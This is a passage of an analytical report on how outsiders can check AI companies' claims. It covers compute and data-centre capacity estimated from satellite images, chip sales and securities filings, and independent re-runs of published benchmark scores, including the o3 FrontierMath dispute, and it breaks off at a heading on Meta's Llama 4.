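IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

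IT power is the electricity that goes to the computing equipment. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Epoch assumes by default that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power at companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere.

The analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, at one building of Google's Omaha data centre. From these figures, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

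Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its model's estimates nearly matched both. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. The model may do worse on new sites, because the analysts tuned it on the same reference data. Manufacturers' specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two.

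An analyst can also misidentify the equipment. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The analysts later learned that they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. A smaller error might have looked plausible and gone unnoticed. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

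Adding up the sites in the database won't give a company's total either. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check, because permits and company publications alone are not enough. Its author worked on Epoch's database, so the recommendation is not independent support for the method.

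### Huawei's Horinger site

To convert a site's power into computing capacity, an analyst must know or guess which chips it contains. The usual unit is the H100 equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100s needed to match the peak speed of the site's chips in 8-bit operations per second.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100 equivalents. The analysts counted a building as operating when it was structurally complete and its cooling fans left coloured motion marks in satellite images. Their total was 41,000 H100 equivalents in May 2026, and it almost doubled in August when they judged that one more building was running.

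The estimate is about 480 H100 equivalents per megawatt, compared with 864 for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Huawei's Ascend chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest chips, so an analyst who assumed the wrong chips would be far off on computing capacity even with the right power figure. The analysts also assumed that 76% of the racks were full, based on the reported rate for the Horinger New Area rather than a count inside Huawei's buildings.

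In a study of Horinger summarised in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Ben Cottier concludes that the site has just 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Horinger would be much smaller than Colossus 2 even if the estimate of its capacity were far too low. If every rack were full and the power estimate were too low by a factor of 1.4, Horinger would have about 149,000 H100 equivalents, which is 1.8 times the study's figure but only 13% of Colossus 2.

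### Estimating a company's chips from sales

Outsiders can also estimate who owns AI chips from the manufacturers' revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-ownership estimates begins with Nvidia's revenue, about half of which comes from a few very large cloud companies, according to Nvidia. Epoch divides that revenue among the companies using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Financial analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11% in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before. Epoch thought this unlikely during a rapid AI expansion, so it raised the share to about 13%.

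The method puts Meta's Nvidia chips at 1.84 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.42 to 2.37 million. Some of these chips were not yet running, because manufacturers record a sale when they deliver the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers, and installation takes more time. Based on an assumed delay of six weeks to six months, Epoch AI estimates that about 74% of the chips Meta owned were in operation.

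Sales records can also be wrong about where chips end up. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers shipped between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents to mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate of the total Nvidia capacity Chinese customers had bought officially since 2022 is 400,000 H100 equivalents.

The sales and satellite methods are not always independent. The ownership estimate for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, comes from the data-centre database, so agreement between the two datasets on xAI does not confirm either estimate.

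### The most training compute a gigawatt could deliver

Epoch's power formula can turn a site's electricity supply into an upper limit on a training claim:

facility power = facility overhead × server overhead × chip power × number of chips

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The processors, memory and networking in its server raise the power per chip to 1,275 watts, or 1.82 times as much. Other computing equipment multiplies this by 1.14, and cooling and power losses multiply it by up to 1.4, for a combined factor of about 1.6. Each H100 therefore needs about 2,035 watts of facility power, so one gigawatt supports about 491,000 of them.

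There are 7.776 million seconds in 90 days. At a peak 8-bit speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, the chips would deliver:

491,000 × 7.776 × 10⁶ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The utilisation is generous, as it should be for an upper limit. DeepSeek-V3's training achieved about 17% of peak 8-bit speed. The result also depends on what a company means by a gigawatt:

| Meaning of "one gigawatt" | Power per H100 | Number of H100s | Training compute in 90 days |
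|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power, 1.4 times IT power | 2,035 W | 491,000 | 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Facility power, 1.2 times IT power | 1,744 W | 573,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| IT power only | 1,454 W | 688,000 | 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The type of chip matters more. A Blackwell chip, from Nvidia's next generation, draws about 2,090 watts of IT power in a GB200 server but counts as 2.53 H100s. A gigawatt of Blackwells would deliver about 76% more computing power than a gigawatt of H100s. If the developer used 16-bit arithmetic, all the totals in the table would halve.

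This calculation can show that a claim is too high. For example, at 40% utilisation, a company could not have trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days on one gigawatt of H100s, whichever of the three meanings of "one gigawatt" it used. If facility power were 1.4 times IT power, even perfect utilisation would yield only 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

This evidence is much less useful for checking a claim that is too low, the kind a company would make to stay below a legal threshold. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 16,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation, which requires 33 MW of facility power. At DeepSeek-V3's lower utilisation, it would need about 78 MW. Epoch AI warns that its database may miss many sites below 100 MW, so a company could train such a model in a building that nobody outside had noticed.

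Large companies have so much computing capacity that the limit it places on their compute figures rarely helps to check them. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had access to 1.19 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could deliver 7.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. McCandlish's statement that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP is well within that limit, but a figure 50 times higher would also be within it.

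### Rented and shared capacity

An upper limit on computing capacity is useful only if the analyst knows which company uses that capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use are listed under other companies. Cloud companies often keep secret which customer uses which site.

The company using a data centre can also change without any visible sign. Colossus 1, SpaceX's older data centre near Memphis, served the company's own AI lab until May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of it. The site holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100 equivalents. An analyst who counted the chips correctly but missed the contract would have credited all the capacity to the wrong developer.

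Amazon's campus in Indiana is easier to attribute to one AI company, because press reports widely describe it as built for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. That is about 40% of Epoch's estimate of Anthropic's total computing capacity, and the rest is harder to trace to particular buildings.

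Cloud companies also sell access to the developers' models, and the developers account for this differently. Anthropic pays for the computing when Amazon or Google serves its Claude models to customers, whereas OpenAI did not pay when Microsoft served OpenAI's models, at least before 2026. Including or excluding this computing capacity could change the estimates by 10% to 25%.

The uncertainty is greater at companies that run an AI lab alongside other businesses. Google's finance chief said about half of the company's machine-learning capacity went to its cloud division in 2025, but part of that half runs models made by Google's own lab, Google DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of the total at 32% to 67%. Its range for Meta's lab is 33% to 80%, because Meta also uses AI chips to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch's analysts call the Meta range "vibe-sy", and the evidence for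 it includes offhand remarks on a podcast.

Even a perfect figure for a lab's computing capacity, like one for its total spending, would not show how much went to training. Epoch's estimates measure the chips available to each developer and do not subtract idle time. Only the company's own compute allocation records could show how chip hours were split between training, experiments, serving customers and sitting idle.

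### Company figures compared with outside estimates

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is one of the best cases for comparing company figures with outside ones. It reported adding 197,000 chips and 290 MW of power in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip. Nearly all of these chips were H100s or the similar H200s, for which Epoch AI's formula gives 1,454 watts. Epoch also used CoreWeave's chip and power figures, with assumed rental prices and 80% utilisation, to predict that the company's 2025 revenue would be $4.93 billion. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

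The match in power per chip checks only a ratio, as does the comparison of tokens with chip-hours. The revenue comparison is a better test because the money came from customers, but an error in the assumed rental price could hide an error in the chip count.

Comparisons for other companies leave more room for interpretation:

| Company and quantity | Company's figure | Outside estimate | Difference |
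|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, power per chip added in 2024 | 1,472 W | 1,454 W | 1% |
| CoreWeave, 2025 revenue | $5.1 billion | $4.93 billion | 3% |
| Meta, H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 | 600,000 (forecast) | 603,000 from Nvidia; 829,000 including AMD | 0.5% or 38% |
| SpaceX, Colossus 1 and 2 in March 2026 | 1.0 GW | 0.83 GW of IT power; 0.99 to 1.16 GW of facility power | 17% below, or consistent |

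Meta announced its forecast in January 2024 and never confirmed whether it came true. The outside estimate matches the forecast almost exactly if the estimate counts only Nvidia's chips, but Meta's forecast was for a total, and Meta also bought chips from AMD.

The SpaceX estimate multiplies the chip counts at the two sites by Epoch's power figures. SpaceX's figure of 1.0 GW looks high if it covers only IT power and reasonable if it includes cooling. Most of the chip counts came from SpaceX, so this too is mainly a test of whether the company's figures are consistent with each other. Satellite images helped more with the timing. SpaceX gave no capacity figure for the end of 2025, but the images suggested that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026.

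Epoch AI compared six sources for the Abilene site, including direct reports of capacity and its own models, and got between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building. It settled on 147 MW. The Financial Times had reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for the same site, but at typical prices those chips would cost about $20 billion. The $40 billion may have included other equipment or a later expansion, so the difference does not show that anyone misstated the number of chips.

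A more serious discrepancy concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI cites an allegation that the company had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia, and that the missing chips may have gone to China. If the allegation is true, the sales records correctly show what Megaspeed bought but overstate the computing capacity it had.

### Securities filings

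Companies that sell shares to the public have a strong legal reason to state their finances accurately. Anthropic prepared for its share sale by filing a registration statement under the US Securities Act of 1933. Under Section 11 of that Act, investors can sue if a registration statement contained a materially false or misleading statement when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

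Section 11 applies to the whole registration statement, so a false data-centre capacity figure in it could create liability even if no auditor had checked the figure. Auditors are liable only for the parts they certify, usually the annual accounts. Quarterly figures are normally unaudited. Plans and forecasts are harder to challenge, because a later change of plan doesn't show that the original statement was false. A training-compute figure in a blog post or interview falls outside Section 11, though US law against securities fraud may still apply if the speaker knowingly misled investors.

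Liability discourages false statements, but it does not mean that a regulator has confirmed a company's claims. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, states that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgement on the document's accuracy, and warns that the information is incomplete and may change.

The filing shows total spending, but converting dollars into FLOP requires knowing the price of compute, which varies widely. Anthropic's compute cost was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini, and nearly $10 billion in the third. Part of the increase came from paying more for the same amount of computing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts short-term purchases at about half of the third-quarter total. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s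 growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic said such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals.

The same spending can rent very different amounts of computing power, depending on the contract. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026. If they are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100 equivalent per hour. Epoch assumes $1.20 to $1.50 for the long cloud contracts Meta signed in 2025. For a quarter, $10 billion would rent about 1 million H100 equivalents at $4.50, or 3.4 million at $1.35, the midpoint of the Meta range. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so outsiders could not tell which chips it had even from an accurate average price.

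Spending commitments are an even weaker guide to present capacity. Anthropic's October filing listed $542 billion to $567 billion for future compute and infrastructure, and in November the company disclosed total commitments of about $895.4 billion, mostly for the same purposes. These sums cannot have paid for any model that Anthropic has already released. Some of the contracts in the October filing last up to 20 years, and others do not start until between 2028 and 2031.

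Suppliers' filings provide a partial check on a buyer's accounts. The newsletter writer capefearadvisors notes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that SpaceX's prospectus lists its agreement with Anthropic separately, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Anthropic's larger deals with Google and Amazon appear in those companies' filings only as part of bigger totals, so outsiders cannot match them with Anthropic's accounts. Google and Amazon also invest in Anthropic and buy access to its models, so they are not fully independent sources.

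Spending and power can also give quite different estimates of computing capacity. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but OpenAI's memo to investors implied that Anthropic had about 75% as much power at the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips, or counted its costs differently. OpenAI may also have misjudged Anthropic's capacity. Monthly figures for power and spending would help separate these explanations, but neither company has published them.

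## Outside re-runs of published benchmark scores

Satellite images and company accounts show almost nothing about what a model can do. Benchmark scores are easier to check, because anyone who can use the model can give it the same test, but few people do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering nearly 50,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark. For 98.2% of the pairings, only one party had reported a score. Developers of downloadable models also seldom include outside results in their own reports. *The novelty exposed* (2026) looked at 40 of these reports and found third-party evaluations in eight. It also found that 22 copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports.

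### Epoch AI's runs of GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has 198 hard science questions, each with four possible answers. Epoch AI compared its own scores with published ones for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. Seven of the published scores came from the developers. Mistral had not reported one for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI used another evaluator's result that Mistral had endorsed.

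| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
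| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large (not self-reported) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary by chance. Epoch AI divided each gap by the standard error of its own score to get a number called z. For GPT-5:

z = (85.7 − 84.5) ÷ 2.2 = 0.55

A gap is significant at the usual 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so the last column of the table is 1.96 times the standard error. The most extreme values of z were 1 and −1, far from either threshold, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 32% of the time. Epoch AI concluded that developers' scores mostly match its own and that systematic overestimation is rare.

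### How large an exaggeration the comparison could miss

The test could easily miss an exaggeration of several points. A gap counted as significant only if it reached 3.9 points for Grok 4, or 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. If the true gap were exactly that large, the measured gap would fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. The true gap would have to be between 5.6 and 9.0 points, depending on the model, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Aldine, the hypothetical company that tested five checkpoints and published the best score, would pass. The gap between its score of 76 and an outsider's 71 has a standard error of 3.2, which gives a z of only 1.6.

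Six of the seven self-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, a pattern that testing each model separately also misses. Across all seven models, the self-reported scores were higher by an average of 1.1 points, or about two questions out of 198. A t-test on the seven gaps gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.1 points for the average. The developers' scores probably run slightly high, though seven models are too few to be sure. This could happen without dishonesty, since a developer knows which settings suit its model and an outsider may lose points to technical faults.

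Epoch AI's standard errors are probably too large for this comparison. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains, a score varies for two reasons. Another set of questions might have been easier or harder, and the model may answer the same question differently on each attempt. With *n* questions and *K* attempts at each:

standard error² = (question variance + answer variance ÷ K) ÷ n

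The developer and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so an unusually easy set would raise both scores equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. Only the variation between attempts should count when judging that gap. The choice of questions does matter if the score is meant to measure general skill in science.

Epoch AI says that evaluators usually run tests like GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results. With eight attempts per question, variation in GPT-5's answers could account for a standard error of at most 0.9 points, so most of the reported standard error of 2.2 points would have to come from the choice of questions. None of the eight gaps is larger than one standard error, which is weak evidence for the same conclusion, because two or three should be larger if the standard errors described how far two runs should differ.

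The formula allows a rough estimate of what a better test of GPT-5 could detect. For right-or-wrong answers, the two variances add up to the score times one minus the score:

question variance + answer variance = 0.845 × 0.155 = 0.131

question variance + answer variance ÷ 8 = 198 × 0.022² = 0.096

Solving these gives an answer variance of about 0.040. If OpenAI also averaged eight attempts, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.7 points, and a gap of 1.4 would be significant. If OpenAI tried each question once, the gap would have to reach about 3.0 to be significant. GPT-5's gap of 1.2 is below both thresholds, though both are much stricter than 4.3. The same calculation doesn't work for Claude Opus 4.1 or DeepSeek R1. Their standard error of 3.2 is what a single attempt per question would give, so the two kinds of variation can't be separated.

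An analyst with both sides' answers could subtract the scores question by question, which statisticians call a paired comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared different models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. A difference had to reach about 11 points to be significant without pairing, but only 2 to 4 points with pairing and repeated attempts. Companies usually keep their question-level results private, so outsiders can rarely make a paired comparison with a company's own run. Epoch AI's comparison is therefore good evidence that these seven developers did not inflate their GPQA Diamond scores by 10 points, but weak evidence on whether they inflated them by 3.

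### Why the same model gets different scores

GPQA Diamond is one of the simplest tests to run, but evaluators don't all run it the same way. In a newsletter article, Epoch AI compared four widely used programs for running it and found that they use different instructions and different default temperatures, from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, a downloadable OpenAI model, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much, so the settings may have had little effect.

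Lowering the temperature can still raise a score without any change to the model. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across the questions, from one-third to certainty. At ordinary temperature, the model scores 67% on average. At zero temperature, it always gives its more probable answer, so it correctly answers every question where its chance was above half and scores 75%.

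The number of attempts can make a larger difference, depending on how the evaluator combines them. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. Averaging many attempts gives it 70% credit. If the evaluator takes a vote of three attempts and at least two must be correct, the model's chance of getting credit rises to 78%. If only one of the three must be correct, it rises to 97%. Epoch AI notes that developers could inflate GPQA Diamond scores by voting, but it found no evidence that they had.

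Differences in grading can also change scores. For GPQA Diamond, graders usually use a program to extract the chosen letter from each answer, and the program may miss a letter in an unexpected format. Some other tests use a second language model to judge the answers or play a customer, and the choice of that model can noticeably change the score.

The harness matters most on agentic tests, in which a model works through many steps using tools. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing faults in real software, Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Testers also run different subsets of the 500 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI runs 484 because the other 16 don't work reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude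 Sonnet 3.7. A model that scored 75% on 477 tasks could score anywhere from about 71.5% to 76% on all 500, depending on how it did on the other 23.

Outsiders also have to reach the model through somebody's service, which can affect the score. MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer service test, between its own interface and the standard one many evaluators use. When Epoch AI ran downloadable models through different hosting companies, some hosts returned empty or incomplete answers. One host did not receive the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Most of these faults lower the outsider's score, so a developer's higher figure may be more accurate.

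Ordinary standard errors cover few of these differences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. This doesn't contradict the calculation for GPT-5, because an evaluator can include variation in the questions that is irrelevant to a comparison and still leave out relevant variation in the set-up.

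### Larger comparisons and agentic tests

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study by Sam Donahue for the research fellowship programme SPAR, found a larger gap than Epoch AI did. Donahue compared 194 self-reported scores with outside scores for the same model and benchmark. The self-reported scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6), and the gap did not differ significantly between US and Chinese developers.

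The average gap of 5.0 points can't all be read as exaggeration. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model matched the names of models and benchmarks across three databases, and judged whether scores were comparable when details of the test set-up were missing. Donahue's audit of the method listed 27 problems, including a bias towards the reasoning versions of models. SPAR's page also presents a pair with a gap of 0.2 points as typical, which is hard to reconcile with the average. Still, the study covers far more scores than Epoch AI's comparison, and its result is a reason not to assume that the close match on GPQA Diamond holds for other tests.

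How closely an outside re-run matches a company's published score can depend on the type of test. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a downloadable model. CAISI got 90% on GPQA Diamond, compared with DeepSeek's own 90.1%, and 74% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with DeepSeek's 80.6%, using DeepSeek's scores as listed by the research firm SemiAnalysis. CAISI had reproduced the GPQA Diamond score to check that it was running the model correctly, so a faulty copy is unlikely to explain the lower SWE-bench Verified score.

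The 6.6-point gap on SWE-bench is too large to be chance alone, since with 500 tasks a gap of about 5.2 points would be significant even without pairing the results task by task. But CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, harness and limit on how much text the model may process. So the gap doesn't show that DeepSeek overstated its score. To find out whether it did, CAISI would have to run the model in DeepSeek's harness with the same limits.

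CAISI mainly criticized DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. For example, V4 Pro scored 46% on the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, against 63% for Claude Opus 4.6. An outsider could reproduce every score in DeepSeek's report without learning that V4 Pro compared less well with US models on other tests.

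CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes it less likely that it picked them to make V4 Pro look weak. However, one of them, CAISI's own programming test PortBench, is not public, so others cannot repeat that measurement. CAISI also belongs to a government with an interest in how US and Chinese models compare. CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on one of its own programming tests.

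Reuel and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. They found 181 groups of results in which different organisations had measured the same model in the same way on the same benchmark. In 94 of these groups (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%. The share was only 7.2% across all pairings with more than one reporting party, so the finding depends heavily on how the results are grouped. The 5% threshold also does not account for chance, which could easily produce a difference that large on a short test.

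Missing details are a clearer problem. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 pairings that both the developer and an outsider had reported, looking for the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as temperature and maximum answer length. The developers' records contained none of these settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. For agentic tests, no result in the whole collection included the evaluation plan or the limits on the model's work, so an outsider who gets a different score usually can't tell why.

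### Errors in the tests themselves

If a test has a wrong answer key, a company and an outsider can both mark a correct answer wrong and get the same score. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, had many such errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a revision on 12 June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems:

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems left |
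|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

The FrontierMath revision raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores from before and after the revision are therefore not comparable, even for the same model. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so OpenAI's scores warrant more caution than other developers' scores.

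SWE-bench Verified had a different kind of error. The benchmark uses hidden tests to check whether a model's repair works. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). OpenAI had picked those 138 because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tasks were therefore more likely to be in the sample, and the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The audit shows faults in at least 16.4% of the 500 tasks, but the full share could be higher because it did not examine the other 362. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid.

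In 49 of the 82 faulty tasks, the hidden tests were too narrow. One test required a function name that was not in the task description, so a working repair that used another name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. The other seven had various faults.

If none of the 82 tasks could be solved from their descriptions, a model that had not seen the answers could score at most 83.6%. But models may have seen the answers, because the tasks come from public software projects. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included a detail that the hidden tests required and that appeared in the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced details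 of some tasks or their solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers found 249. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair can pass. The best models' pass rate had risen to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the test.

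### Released and unreleased models

A careful re-run of a released model can show whether it reaches roughly the published score under a stated set-up. Re-runs are most reliable for downloadable models, because anyone can test the same file again. When a model runs only on the company's computers, outsiders rely on the company to keep the same version under the same name. They also need to know which version the company tested, which was at issue in the disputes over OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4. Scores can also change, as Fortune (2026) reported about the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

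A re-run that matches the published score doesn't show that the model has the skill the test is supposed to measure. If the developer trained the model on the questions, an outsider will get the same inflated score. A re-run also doesn't reveal selective reporting.

Outsiders can't re-run a test on an unreleased model unless the company gives them access. Waiting for release doesn't fully solve the problem, because some models are never released and the company may train others further before releasing them. If Aldine reports 80% for an internal model in March and outsiders get 76% from the released version in June, the difference could come from extra safety training, a different harness or a false report.

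*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post on LessWrong, notes that Epoch AI and the testing company Artificial Analysis run some of their evaluations on models already in use, and that other organisations already work with developers on some safety tests. It proposes that independent organisations run every benchmark a company reports when it releases a model. Companies could also give these organisations their internal tests to run on other developers' models, while keeping the questions private.

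## Published scores that changed or depended on special conditions

Comparisons of many scores give an average gap between companies' figures and outsiders', but they rarely explain any single gap. The disputed launches of OpenAI's o3, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are documented well enough to try to explain the gap in each case.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

According to The Decoder, OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 that its unreleased model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models such as GPT-4 had solved less than 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured its score at about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

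Chance can't explain the difference between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's. OpenAI used 180 problems, so its score of 25.2% means about 45 correct solutions. Epoch AI used 290 problems, and o3 solved about 29, or 10%. The 15-point gap is roughly four times its standard error.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why OpenAI's result differed: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computation per problem, or used different problems. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs and doesn't estimate how much each reason contributed.

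The change in problems probably explains little. If all 180 earlier problems stayed in the benchmark, and o3 had solved all ten problems that Epoch AI made public and left out of its test, about 35 solved problems would remain among the 290. o3's December performance would then give a score of 12% if it failed every added problem, and more if it solved any.

The model had changed too. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, ran both versions on the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of 100 unpublished tasks. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives scores of 76% and 88% for the December preview at two levels of computation, and 41% and 53% for the released model at low and medium effort. The released model returned no answer to seven tasks at medium effort, but solving all seven would have raised its score to no more than 60%.

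OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the preview and released versions of o3 were different models, and that customers could not get as much computation as was available to the preview. OpenAI also described the released model as smaller, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but did not train the released model directly on that dataset.

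ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two scores for the o3 preview, one from a run with 6 samples per task and one from a run with 1,024. The second run used 172 times as much computation and scored 12 points higher. Even with 6 samples, the preview scored at least 16 points higher than the released model, so the 1,024-sample setting can't account for the whole drop between the preview and the released model on that test.

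OpenAI's announcement of o3 contained two FrontierMath scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%, according to Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician. The announcement of the smaller o3-mini also gave a lower and a higher score, and Epoch AI's own test of that model gave 11%. Glazer did not know how OpenAI got the higher scores, but suggested heavy computation, tools or a vote among many answers. For both models, Epoch AI's result was close to OpenAI's lower score. Most of the gap between Epoch AI's results and OpenAI's higher scores therefore seems to come from test conditions, though the change of model may have contributed.

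Epoch AI's test conditions may also have lowered o3's score. In November 2025 it raised the token budget for each problem tenfold, because models were increasingly reaching the limit. It had tested o3 under the smaller budget, so the released model might have scored higher than 10% with more tokens.

Another suspicion, that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath's solutions, is harder to settle. OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's original 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI also had the solutions, except those for a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing after the announcement. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, the model should do much worse on those 50. The drop from 25% to 10% is not evidence of such training, because the other differences could explain it.

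### Meta's Llama 4

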